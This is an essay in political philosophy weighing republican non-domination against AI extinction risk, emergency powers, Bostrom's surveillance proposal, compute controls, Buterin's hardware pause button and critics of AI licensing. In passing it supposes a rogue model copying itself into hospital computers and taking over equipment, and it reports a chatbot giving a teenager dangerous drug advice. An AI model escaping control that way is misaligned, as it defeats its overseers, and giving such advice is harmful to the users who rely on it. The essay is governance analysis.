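Pettit's own description of non-domination in *Republicanism* suggests a solution. He describes it as a position that someone enjoys while living among other people, none of whom dominates them. Nobody enjoys that position in an empty world, and the plague takes away the slaves' only chance of ever enjoying it. The goal should therefore be that people live undominated lives, including those who are dominated now. This still doesn't fully explain what is wrong with the plague, because death is bad for slaves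 for many reasons besides the freedom they might have had. Republicans can say so, as long as they treat freedom as one good among several.

Republicans whose goal is for people to live free from domination have a very strong reason to prevent extinction, because every undominated life in the future depends on it. They could accept years under an office that people do not control if that were the only way for humanity to survive and people could regain control afterwards.

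Absolutists conclude instead that if a company's model kills everyone, the state has still respected the constraint completely, because the state itself has dominated nobody. They can say that the company did wrong and the officials did not. A Kantian should find this hard to accept, because a state that let one company kill everyone would have failed as badly as possible to secure people's independence from one another.

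### Extinction compared with a permanent master

Promoters have a harder choice if humanity can survive only under a permanent master. If all that matters is that people live undominated, survival on those terms would be no better than extinction, since nobody would live undominated in either case. Sparrow says that the arrival of even a friendly superintelligence would be disastrous for humanity, but he doesn't claim that being its pet is as bad as being dead.

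Most people would choose life as a kindly master's pet over extinction. They would keep their friends, their music and much of their work. A master who seemed permanent might also lose power someday, whereas extinction is irreversible. But a cruel tyranny that could never be overthrown might be worse than extinction, because billions of people would be born into it. Some people say they would rather die than be slaves, but an official who refused to save the world on those grounds would be making that choice for eight billion people, not just for himself.

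How bad extinction is compared with domination matters because measures against one can increase the risk of the other. Suppose a world authority over AI would lower the chance of extinction from 5 to 1 percent but raise the chance of permanent domination from 1 to 6 percent. It would be worth creating only if extinction were more than 1.25 times as bad as domination. Grace and colleagues' survey is little help because an estimate that combines extinction with permanent disempowerment can't show whether an authority has reduced the total risk or only exchanged one danger for the other.

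### Emergency powers with an end date

Republicans have traditionally dealt with emergencies by granting great power for a short time. Rome's dictators were limited to six months in office. As Rost notes, they were also supposed to preserve the constitution and had no authority to change it. A dictator couldn't appoint himself. One of the consuls named him, normally at the Senate's request, so the person who gained the power didn't decide whether there was an emergency.

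Machiavelli, the Florentine republican, thought that the dictatorship did Rome only good while it kept to these limits, and that letting men command for too long ruined the republic. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had armies, so the rules about appointment no longer restrained them.

Pettit's example of Andrea and Bob suggests how a republican can defend such an office. Bob holds Andrea's keys but doesn't dominate her, because she can have them back on a day's notice. Similarly, a people that grants emergency powers for six months has in effect agreed to six months' notice. This defense works only if the holder can't use the powers to lengthen the term, as Bob could if he were able to change the locks. So emergency powers should never include postponing elections, closing courts or censoring critics.

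Some modern laws follow the Roman pattern quite closely. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations, but these lapse within seven days of being put before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. They expire after thirty days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Ministers can't use them to ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, the government instead relied on other laws that gave Parliament weaker control, so the limits in the 2004 Act didn't apply.

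The American law is much weaker. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency and renew it every year by giving notice. Congress can pass a resolution to end the emergency, but the president can veto it. In 2019, both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 has lasted for more than forty-five years.

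Rost reports that John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino think the Roman model itself is flawed, because its means of granting power are stronger than its means of getting it back. In France, for example, the government declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. It ended two years later, only after parliament had written several of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

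One remedy is to make each renewal harder than the last. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. A simple majority can extend it once, for up to three months, but every later extension needs 60 percent. Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) raising the required majority further, to 70 and then 80 percent. A president's party could rarely reach 80 percent alone, so the emergency would end unless much of the opposition also thought it was real.

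An AI emergency law could work in the same way. The legislature would have to confirm the emergency within days, the orders could cover only models and data centers, and each renewal would need a larger majority. This would suit a sudden danger, such as a model that had copied itself into hospital computers, since the emergency would end once engineers removed it. It would be much less suited to a lasting danger. If anyone with a laptop could use a freely available model to design a deadly virus, the danger would last as long as the model did. A government would then have to either let the powers lapse while people were still at risk or renew them indefinitely.

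### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers lasting dangers of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls so far mainly through luck. Nuclear bombs need materials that are very hard to make, but if physicists had discovered how to make one from glass, metal and a battery, each of millions of people could have destroyed a city, and a few would have done so.

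Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" argues that in a vulnerable world, civilization would almost certainly be devastated unless it left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity. In the default condition, which holds today, states can't reliably stop people from secretly breaking the law, no body can reliably make states cooperate, and some people would cause great destruction if they could. Since it is hard to change everyone's motives, Bostrom concentrates on extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around their neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to computers for analysis. When the computers detect something suspicious, an officer looks at the recording.

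Bostrom says only that the hypothesis gives us a reason to want such policing and governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. His case therefore depends on forecasts in the way described above. He also warns that anyone who builds a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" takes a risk, even if they never mean it to be used. He suggests reducing that risk by requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate, and by showing each official only the information they need.

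Some critics still think the risk of centralized control is too great. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian governments are much more likely to last if they have no rivals, because their subjects and leaders then have no freer, richer country to compare their own with. He guessed that a world totalitarian government had a 0.1 percent chance of arising within a thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and a 25 percent chance if it fell to one. Robin Hanson, also an economist, warned in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* (2018) that a single government could also make one mistake that was fatal for everyone.

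Caplan admits that his figures are guesses, but they show how much added risk of totalitarianism Bostrom's case has to outweigh. If permanent totalitarianism is half as bad as extinction, raising its probability by 24.9 percentage points is equivalent to adding about 12 points of extinction risk. World government would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than that over the same thousand years. Someone who thinks black balls are likely could easily believe it would, but someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure for AI would have to think most of the danger comes from other sources to reach the same conclusion.

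A republican has a further objection to the tags, which holds even if officials never abuse them. Lovett and Pettit think that a public controls its government only if its members can expect one another to join in resisting abuses. People usually learn this by talking to each other. If officials heard every such conversation, they could separate the organisers before anyone else knew that a protest was coming. Elections and courts might continue, and several independent bodies might have to approve each search, but the public would have lost its ability to act together, which is what makes these institutions answer to it. So surveillance on this scale would probably create arbitrary power even if a democracy voted for it and wrote careful rules.

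This gives republicans a reason to take compute control more seriously. The tags are necessary only after a dangerous capability has spread to ordinary people. Before that, a government can prevent some catastrophic technologies from being invented by inspecting a few dozen large data centers and counting their chips, without listening to private conversations. An accountable inspectorate would dominate far fewer people than the tags would, and perhaps nobody.

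But this opportunity may not last. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a model that takes a giant data center to train today may take only an office full of machines in a few years. To detect such training, inspectors would have to visit many more buildings and eventually people's homes.

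## What opponents of AI licensing and compute control actually argue

Opponents of AI licensing and compute control often warn that enforcement would require searching people's homes. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote that somebody will eventually build a superintelligent AI unless a world government can stop every small group working with a few chips and laptops. This warning is a prediction about what enforcement would take, so it would be much weaker if engineers found a way to detect dangerous training without entering anyone's home.

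Some opponents of AI licensing and compute control would withdraw their objection if the policy succeeded. Their objection rests on a prediction, for example that licensing will slow innovation, weaken security or entrench large firms. Others who would still object may be claiming a right against interference, as Nozick's followers do, or objecting to who would hold the power, as republicans do.

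The test for a non-domination objection is whether it would remain if the people holding the power used it well. If a critic says licensing will leave five companies in charge of AI, for example, the question is whether they would still object if all five behaved well. Few critics answer this directly, so classifying their objections requires judging from what they wrote.

### Predictions about gatekeepers, safety and growth

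Opponents commonly predict that restricting access to AI models would concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research group fast.ai, developed this prediction at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Nobody can make a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, that is useless for doing harm. Howard therefore argues that the only way to ensure people never misuse an AI model is to stop them from using it directly and offer them a restricted service like ChatGPT. But people inside the companies would still have full access. If AI became very powerful, rich groups would train their own models to keep up, and unscrupulous groups would steal models. Howard thinks such groups could become stronger than any state, and that large differences in power have historically led to "violence and subservience of whole societies".

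The weak step in Howard's argument is the demand for certainty. A licensing office that accepted some misuse, as governments accept some road accidents, could let people download nearly every model and restrict only the most dangerous few. The rest of the argument is a series of forecasts. If twenty years of licensing produced no such groups, little of the argument would survive except perhaps the worry about subservience. But Howard also warns that the effects may be irreversible, so the evidence might arrive too late to help. He wrote in 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model available, so the essay is better evidence of how opponents argue than of what he thinks now.

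Others have made the same prediction more briefly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on social media in October 2023 that if campaigns about the dangers of AI succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI". Mark Surman of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told the US Senate in a written statement that restrictive licensing would turn a few dominant companies into "AI's gatekeepers". More than 1,800 people, including LeCun and the journalist Maria Ressa, have signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023), which calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". The signatories fear that hasty regulation will concentrate power "in ways that hurt competition and innovation". On this wording, concentrated power is bad because of its effects. The signatories also say they disagree about how developers should release open models, so we can infer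 little about anyone's reasons from the number of signatures.

Whether licensing would create gatekeepers depends on whom it covers. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have required safety tests only for models costing more than $100 million to train. Many critics called it a threat to open-source AI. Buterin disagreed in *d/acc* (2025) because the threshold would have exempted nearly every open model. He thought the problem was that the threshold would soon be out of date, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly trained an excellent model for $6 million.

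Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a 2026 newsletter article about the FRONTIER Act, raises the same issue. It concedes that the bill's strictest duties fall only on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending. The writer worries instead about the private assessors who would examine those developers, and compares them to bridge inspectors. If only three firms may inspect, every appointment takes nine months, and an engineer never learns why her design failed, the shortage works like a ban. The writer suggests asking whether a new laboratory could understand the rules, budget for them and comply before its money ran out. An economist could answer that within a few years of the law's passage. But even if appointments were faster, the engineer could still object that she was never told why her design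 failed.

Some predictions concern growth or safety instead of market power, and better data could refute each of them. Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* predicts that open models could do a great deal for innovation and growth if governments don't restrict them. Adam Thierer, who also expects the government to misuse the AI Kill Switch Act, told Reason that rules of this kind create "a sort of false baseline of safety", because companies meet the minimum and stop competing to be safer. Reason cites the American commercial drone industry, which it says hardly exists after years of approvals and paperwork.

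Data could also refute most of what politicians said about slowing AI down. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump replied that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said only that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Neither man objected to unchecked power. Without a new law, officials would keep the loosely controlled powers they had used against Anthropic in June, so a republican might want Congress to act precisely because Trump's administration is using them.

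### When every event confirms the prediction

People can be as reluctant to give up predictions as principles. Representative Lieu took the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for his kill-switch bill. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew the opposite lesson. According to Reason, he said the attack proved "a point we've long believed", that AI safety will come from openness and broad access for defenders, not from one company working in secret.

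Delangue may well be right, but it is hard to think of a cyberattack that he would have taken as evidence against openness, or that Lieu would have taken as evidence against a kill switch. An objection is still a prediction even if its holder always finds a way to reconcile it with events. By contrast, events can't refute the claim that nobody may hold unchecked power, because that claim doesn't predict anything. People who make predictions can show that they mean them by saying in advance what would change their minds. Delangue could say, for instance, how many attacks using downloadable models in a year would be too many.

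Some opponents have changed position as their view of the danger changed. In a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because outsiders could inspect them, and that they would keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Someone who believed withholding a model wronged the public could not have changed position so easily.

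### Rights to compute and to publish

Opponents most plainly claim a right against interference in the campaign for right-to-compute laws. The State Policy Network's complaint about "permissioned" computing would apply even if every applicant got a free licence within a minute. Montana's statutory right is weaker, because the state can override it with evidence.

An older version of the claim comes from the 1990s, when the US government tried to limit the spread of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan retell the story in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Officials treated encryption as something like a weapon, restricted its export, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the source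 code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

The T-shirt printed with encryption code could make either of two points. One is that code is speech, so a government may not ban it any more than it may ban a slogan. The other is that no government can stop the spread of code short enough to fit on a shirt. The first point would hold even if the export rules had worked perfectly. Opponents of AI licensing who cite the encryption dispute should say which point they mean, because the second is much weaker for AI. The weights of a large model are too big to print on a shirt, and hardly anyone could run them at home.

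### Complaints about who would hold the power

An objection that mentions power isn't necessarily republican. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), by the philosopher Seth Lazar with Howard and Narayanan, states in its subtitle that history suggests the greatest risks come "from the people who control" a technology. This is a claim about where harm usually comes from, so a long period in which those people did no harm would count against it, whatever Lazar thinks about authority elsewhere.

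Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, comes closer to republican language with a headline warning that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI technology "on a Whim". This might mean that officials will act capriciously, or that nothing would stop them if they did. The headline overstates the second point, since the bill requires an incident first, although it defines "incident" loosely. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, are more precise. They say the kill-switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Better drafting could answer much of that complaint, so it differs from the claim that nobody may have a kill switch.

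Buterin explains his objection to the holders of power more fully than most opponents do. In 2023 he complained of "far too many plans to save the world" that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope they use it wisely. His example was the OpenAI board, which had just fired Sam Altman. He called the board undemocratic and unaccountable because it acted on secret information and refused to explain its reasoning until employees threatened to leave. This complaint would hold even if the board was right about Altman. In the same essay, Buterin also predicted that top-down regulation might lower the risk of extinction but raise the risk of permanent totalitarian rule.

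### Buterin's pause button

A change in Buterin's position helps separate his principle from his predictions. Critics who worry about AI safety told him that superintelligence might be only a few years away, too soon to build the defences he favoured. In *d/acc* (short for decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration), he called this the most compelling argument against his earlier essay. He still preferred to rely on liability for damage, and suggested extending it to the owners of any equipment that a rogue AI takes over, so that everyone would have a reason to secure their computers. But if he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years.

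Vitalik Buterin described how a pause button for AI hardware might work. Makers of industrial AI hardware would add a security chip that lets a machine run only if it receives a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. A signature would cover every machine in the world or none, so nobody could approve one laboratory and not another. Ordinary laptops would be exempt. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* reports that he still preferred a pause button of this kind in December 2025, when Senator Sanders was calling for a moratorium on data centers.

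Buterin therefore accepts drastic compute control when the risk seems high enough, but he insists that nobody may use it selectively. In Pettit's terms, the design removes discriminatory power. An official who disliked one company could not stop it without also stopping its rivals and, if the hardware rule held, his own country's military. This addresses Buterin's worry that under ordinary regulation governments exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

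The design leaves each of the three bodies a lot of discretionary power. Requiring three signatures usually makes an action harder, but here the machines need all three to keep running, so any one body could stop nearly all the world's AI computing by declining to sign for a week. A republican would want to know who could overrule or replace a body that did this for a bad reason.

Buterin also says that having the ability to pause "would cause little harm to developers" until someone uses it. This is almost the opposite of premise 3, since Pettit could object to an unchecked off switch before anyone used it. Buterin objects strongly to secret or selective power, and much less to unused power.

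### Arguments that combine principle and prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan give the clearest example of a mixed argument. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it has three features. It restricts people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated. It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses ordinary lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. The more of these features a measure has, they say, the stronger its justification must be.

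Evidence of danger would answer the objection that a measure is premature, but not the objection that it burdens people who have done no wrong, which is a claim about liberty. The objection to bypassing lawmakers is the closest to Pettit's view in any of these texts, because the two writers say that ordinary procedures exist to keep restrictions on liberty democratically accountable, not that emergency orders will turn out badly. But each of these features only raises the standard of justification, so the writers' principles work like the pro tanto complaints described earlier, and a big enough danger can outweigh them.

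Opponents also predict that trying to stop the spread of dangerous AI will fail. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals catch up within months. If controls delay the spread by only a few months, a government that wants a longer delay will have to restrict downloadable models, then ordinary access to capable ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Each new technology would bring demands for similar controls. Opponents would rather spend money on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from attacks, for example by finding security flaws in hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

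Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), relied more on prediction. They argued that drastic interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. They also made reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy, so better evidence could presumably change their views. In their 2026 essay, written while the June executive order was still a rumour, they wrote more about liberty and accountability. By then officials had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, so government control of AI companies was no longer hypothetical.

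Some opponents of AI licensing and compute control call American export controls on chips a "modest" intervention, because countries often restrict sales of sensitive goods. A republican would disagree, since the foreigners affected by the controls can hardly contest them. By Pettit's standards, the controls may therefore be more arbitrary than a domestic licence that anyone can appeal.

Arguments that combine a prediction with a value claim fail in different ways, depending on whether the value claim relies on the prediction. In Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, the two are independent. The complaint about emergency orders would still hold if controls proved durable, and the prediction that controls will erode would still hold if Congress passed a proper law. The gatekeeper argument, by contrast, predicts that licensing will leave a few companies with unchecked power, and claims that nobody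 should have such power even if they use it well. That value claim might be unanswerable, but it doesn't apply if licensing doesn't concentrate the industry. The republican objection depends on facts in the same way.

Mozilla (2024), in a letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged "great caution" about regulating the publication of open models. Its reasons include innovation, competition, security and "protecting rights and freedoms". Mozilla also asked officials to consider the marginal risk of open models, meaning the danger they add beyond what people could do without them. This request implies that a high marginal risk would matter. How much of Mozilla's case would then remain depends on how seriously it meant the appeal to rights and freedoms.

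### Speakers with something to gain

Many of these speakers have a stake in the outcome. Delangue's company, Hugging Face, hosts open models, so it needs people to be allowed to publish them. Zuckerberg noted in his 2024 letter that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, which meant that giving them away cost Meta less than it would have cost OpenAI. On the other side, Amuse on X relays a report that OpenAI's lobbyists support some provisions of the FRONTIER Act.

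Opponents sometimes reject AI companies' warnings because they distrust the companies' motives. In 2024 Mozilla said that the closed companies' talk of misuse hid "a clear agenda to stifle competition". Trump, replying to Amodei, was suspicious for the opposite reason, because he could not see why an industry would ask for rules that would ruin it.

Neither point shows whether the warnings are true. A laboratory that hopes a licensing law will eliminate its competitors may still be right that its newest model can help someone make a pathogen, and independent tests would be better evidence of that than the laboratory's finances. Motive matters more when outsiders have to take somebody's word, for example about internal tests that nobody else can repeat. It also makes the withdrawal test harder to apply. A company that profits from open models may sincerely say that it objects to licensing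 because approvals are slow, then find a different reason to object if approvals become fast.

### Freedom from private power on the other side

Supporters of licensing often appeal to freedom too, but they mean freedom from control by companies. Representative Jayapal's charter proposal covers control of the industry as well as safety testing. According to Broadband Breakfast, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, so that chip and cloud companies couldn't control the models that depend on them. Union and public-interest representatives would sit on boards, and the government could break up a company that used its market dominance to lock in its users. Senator Sanders wanted his moratorium on data centers partly to secure democratic control over AI, which he thinks billionaires are using at ordinary people's expense.

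The withdrawal test also applies to supporters. Jayapal opens an October 2026 article in *The Capitol Forum* with Sam, a 19-year-old who died after asking ChatGPT for advice about drugs. By her account, it gave him dangerous medical information and failed to alert anyone when he said he was having trouble breathing. If chatbots stopped giving such advice, that argument for charters would weaken. By contrast, her rule separating infrastructure from models would still bind a cloud company that had always treated its customers fairly. The rule therefore seems to rest either on a forecast that such companies will eventually abuse their position or on the republican idea that customers shouldn't have to rely on the companies' restraint.

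Surman and Jayapal both want to limit the power of dominant AI companies, but he thinks licensing would hand AI to a few of them, and she thinks it could weaken their control. Her version would also require the smallest AI companies to get charters, which is the kind of burden he warns about, so he could object to that part even if he liked the rest. No opponent here defends corporate power as such, and republicans who treat non-domination as a goal could settle much of the dispute by finding out which rules leave users with more alternatives.

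### What surveys can show

Surveys measure how worried people are about AI but give little evidence of why. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll, reported by Politico, in which six in ten American adults thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity", and half said that developers should pause. Trust in both government and companies seems low. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

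In 2023 Buterin ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would rather see one body monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or everyone's AI delayed by ten years. Most respondents chose delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them, whether the proposed monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. He concluded in *My techno-optimism* that licensing proposals had met resistance "precisely because people don't want to see anyone monopolize something so powerful".

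The polls can't support the word "precisely". Each was small and was answered by people who happened to see it. Licensing also isn't a monopoly. And a respondent could prefer delay because they expected the monopolist to do terrible things, opposed any monopoly, even one that went well, or didn't want advanced AI soon. A ten-year delay would itself need somebody to enforce it, which the question didn't mention.

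None of these surveys separates predictions from rights claims or from complaints about who holds the power. A better one would describe a ten-year-old AI licensing board, randomly telling respondents either that it had a clean record or that it had abused its power, and either that courts could overrule it or that nobody could. If 70 percent supported the clean board with courts and 68 percent supported it without them, most people would seem to care about results. If the second figure were 40 percent, many would seem to care about control. The survey would also have to ask how likely the board was to go wrong in future and compare people who gave the same answer, because someone who opposes the unchecked board might only be predicting abuse. To identify followers of Nozick, it could add a board that immediately grants every application and ask who still objects.

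### How much would survive good results

Without such a survey, a rough estimate has to come from the texts.

| Speaker | Main objection | What would probably remain if the measure worked and officials used it well |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Regulation would ruin the industry over an imaginary danger | Nothing |
| Thierer | Officials will misuse the power, and companies will do the minimum | Little |
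| Zuckerberg | Open models are safer and spread power | Little |
| Amuse on X | Scarce assessors will shut out new companies | A complaint if rejected developers got no reasons |
| LeCun | A few companies will control AI | Perhaps a complaint about depending on them |
| Howard | A few groups will gain overwhelming power | Perhaps a complaint about subservience |
| Mozilla | Closed AI is less safe and hurts competition | An appeal to rights and freedoms |
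| Kapoor and Narayanan | Controls will erode and then escalate | Complaints about emergency powers and about burdening the innocent |
| Buterin | Small, secretive groups will control AI, perhaps forever | A complaint about secret or selective power |
| State Policy Network | People shouldn't need permission to compute | All of it |

Between four and seven of these ten opponents, depending on how generously one reads them, make some argument that would hold even if the results were good. Only the State Policy Network makes this its main argument, and its objection is libertarian. Only Buterin, Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly state the specifically republican complaint, that people shouldn't be subject to power they can't check, and none of the three is an absolutist about it.

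The count is based on ten hand-picked speakers, too few to represent the opposition as a whole. The sample leans heavily towards Americans and supporters of open-source software. It includes hardly any of the citizens who speak at state hearings, who may talk about liberty more than economists do. A sample that started with gun-rights groups or privacy campaigners would probably include more claims of principle.

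Published arguments also understate opponents' principles because people who write to a Senate committee or a regulator choose arguments that officials will act on, and officials ask about costs and security. An opponent might believe that no one should have the final say over AI and still write only about start-ups. Others mainly fear lower profits but write about liberty. The best evidence of what opponents believe would come from asking them now, before any licensing board has a record, what record would make them support such a board.
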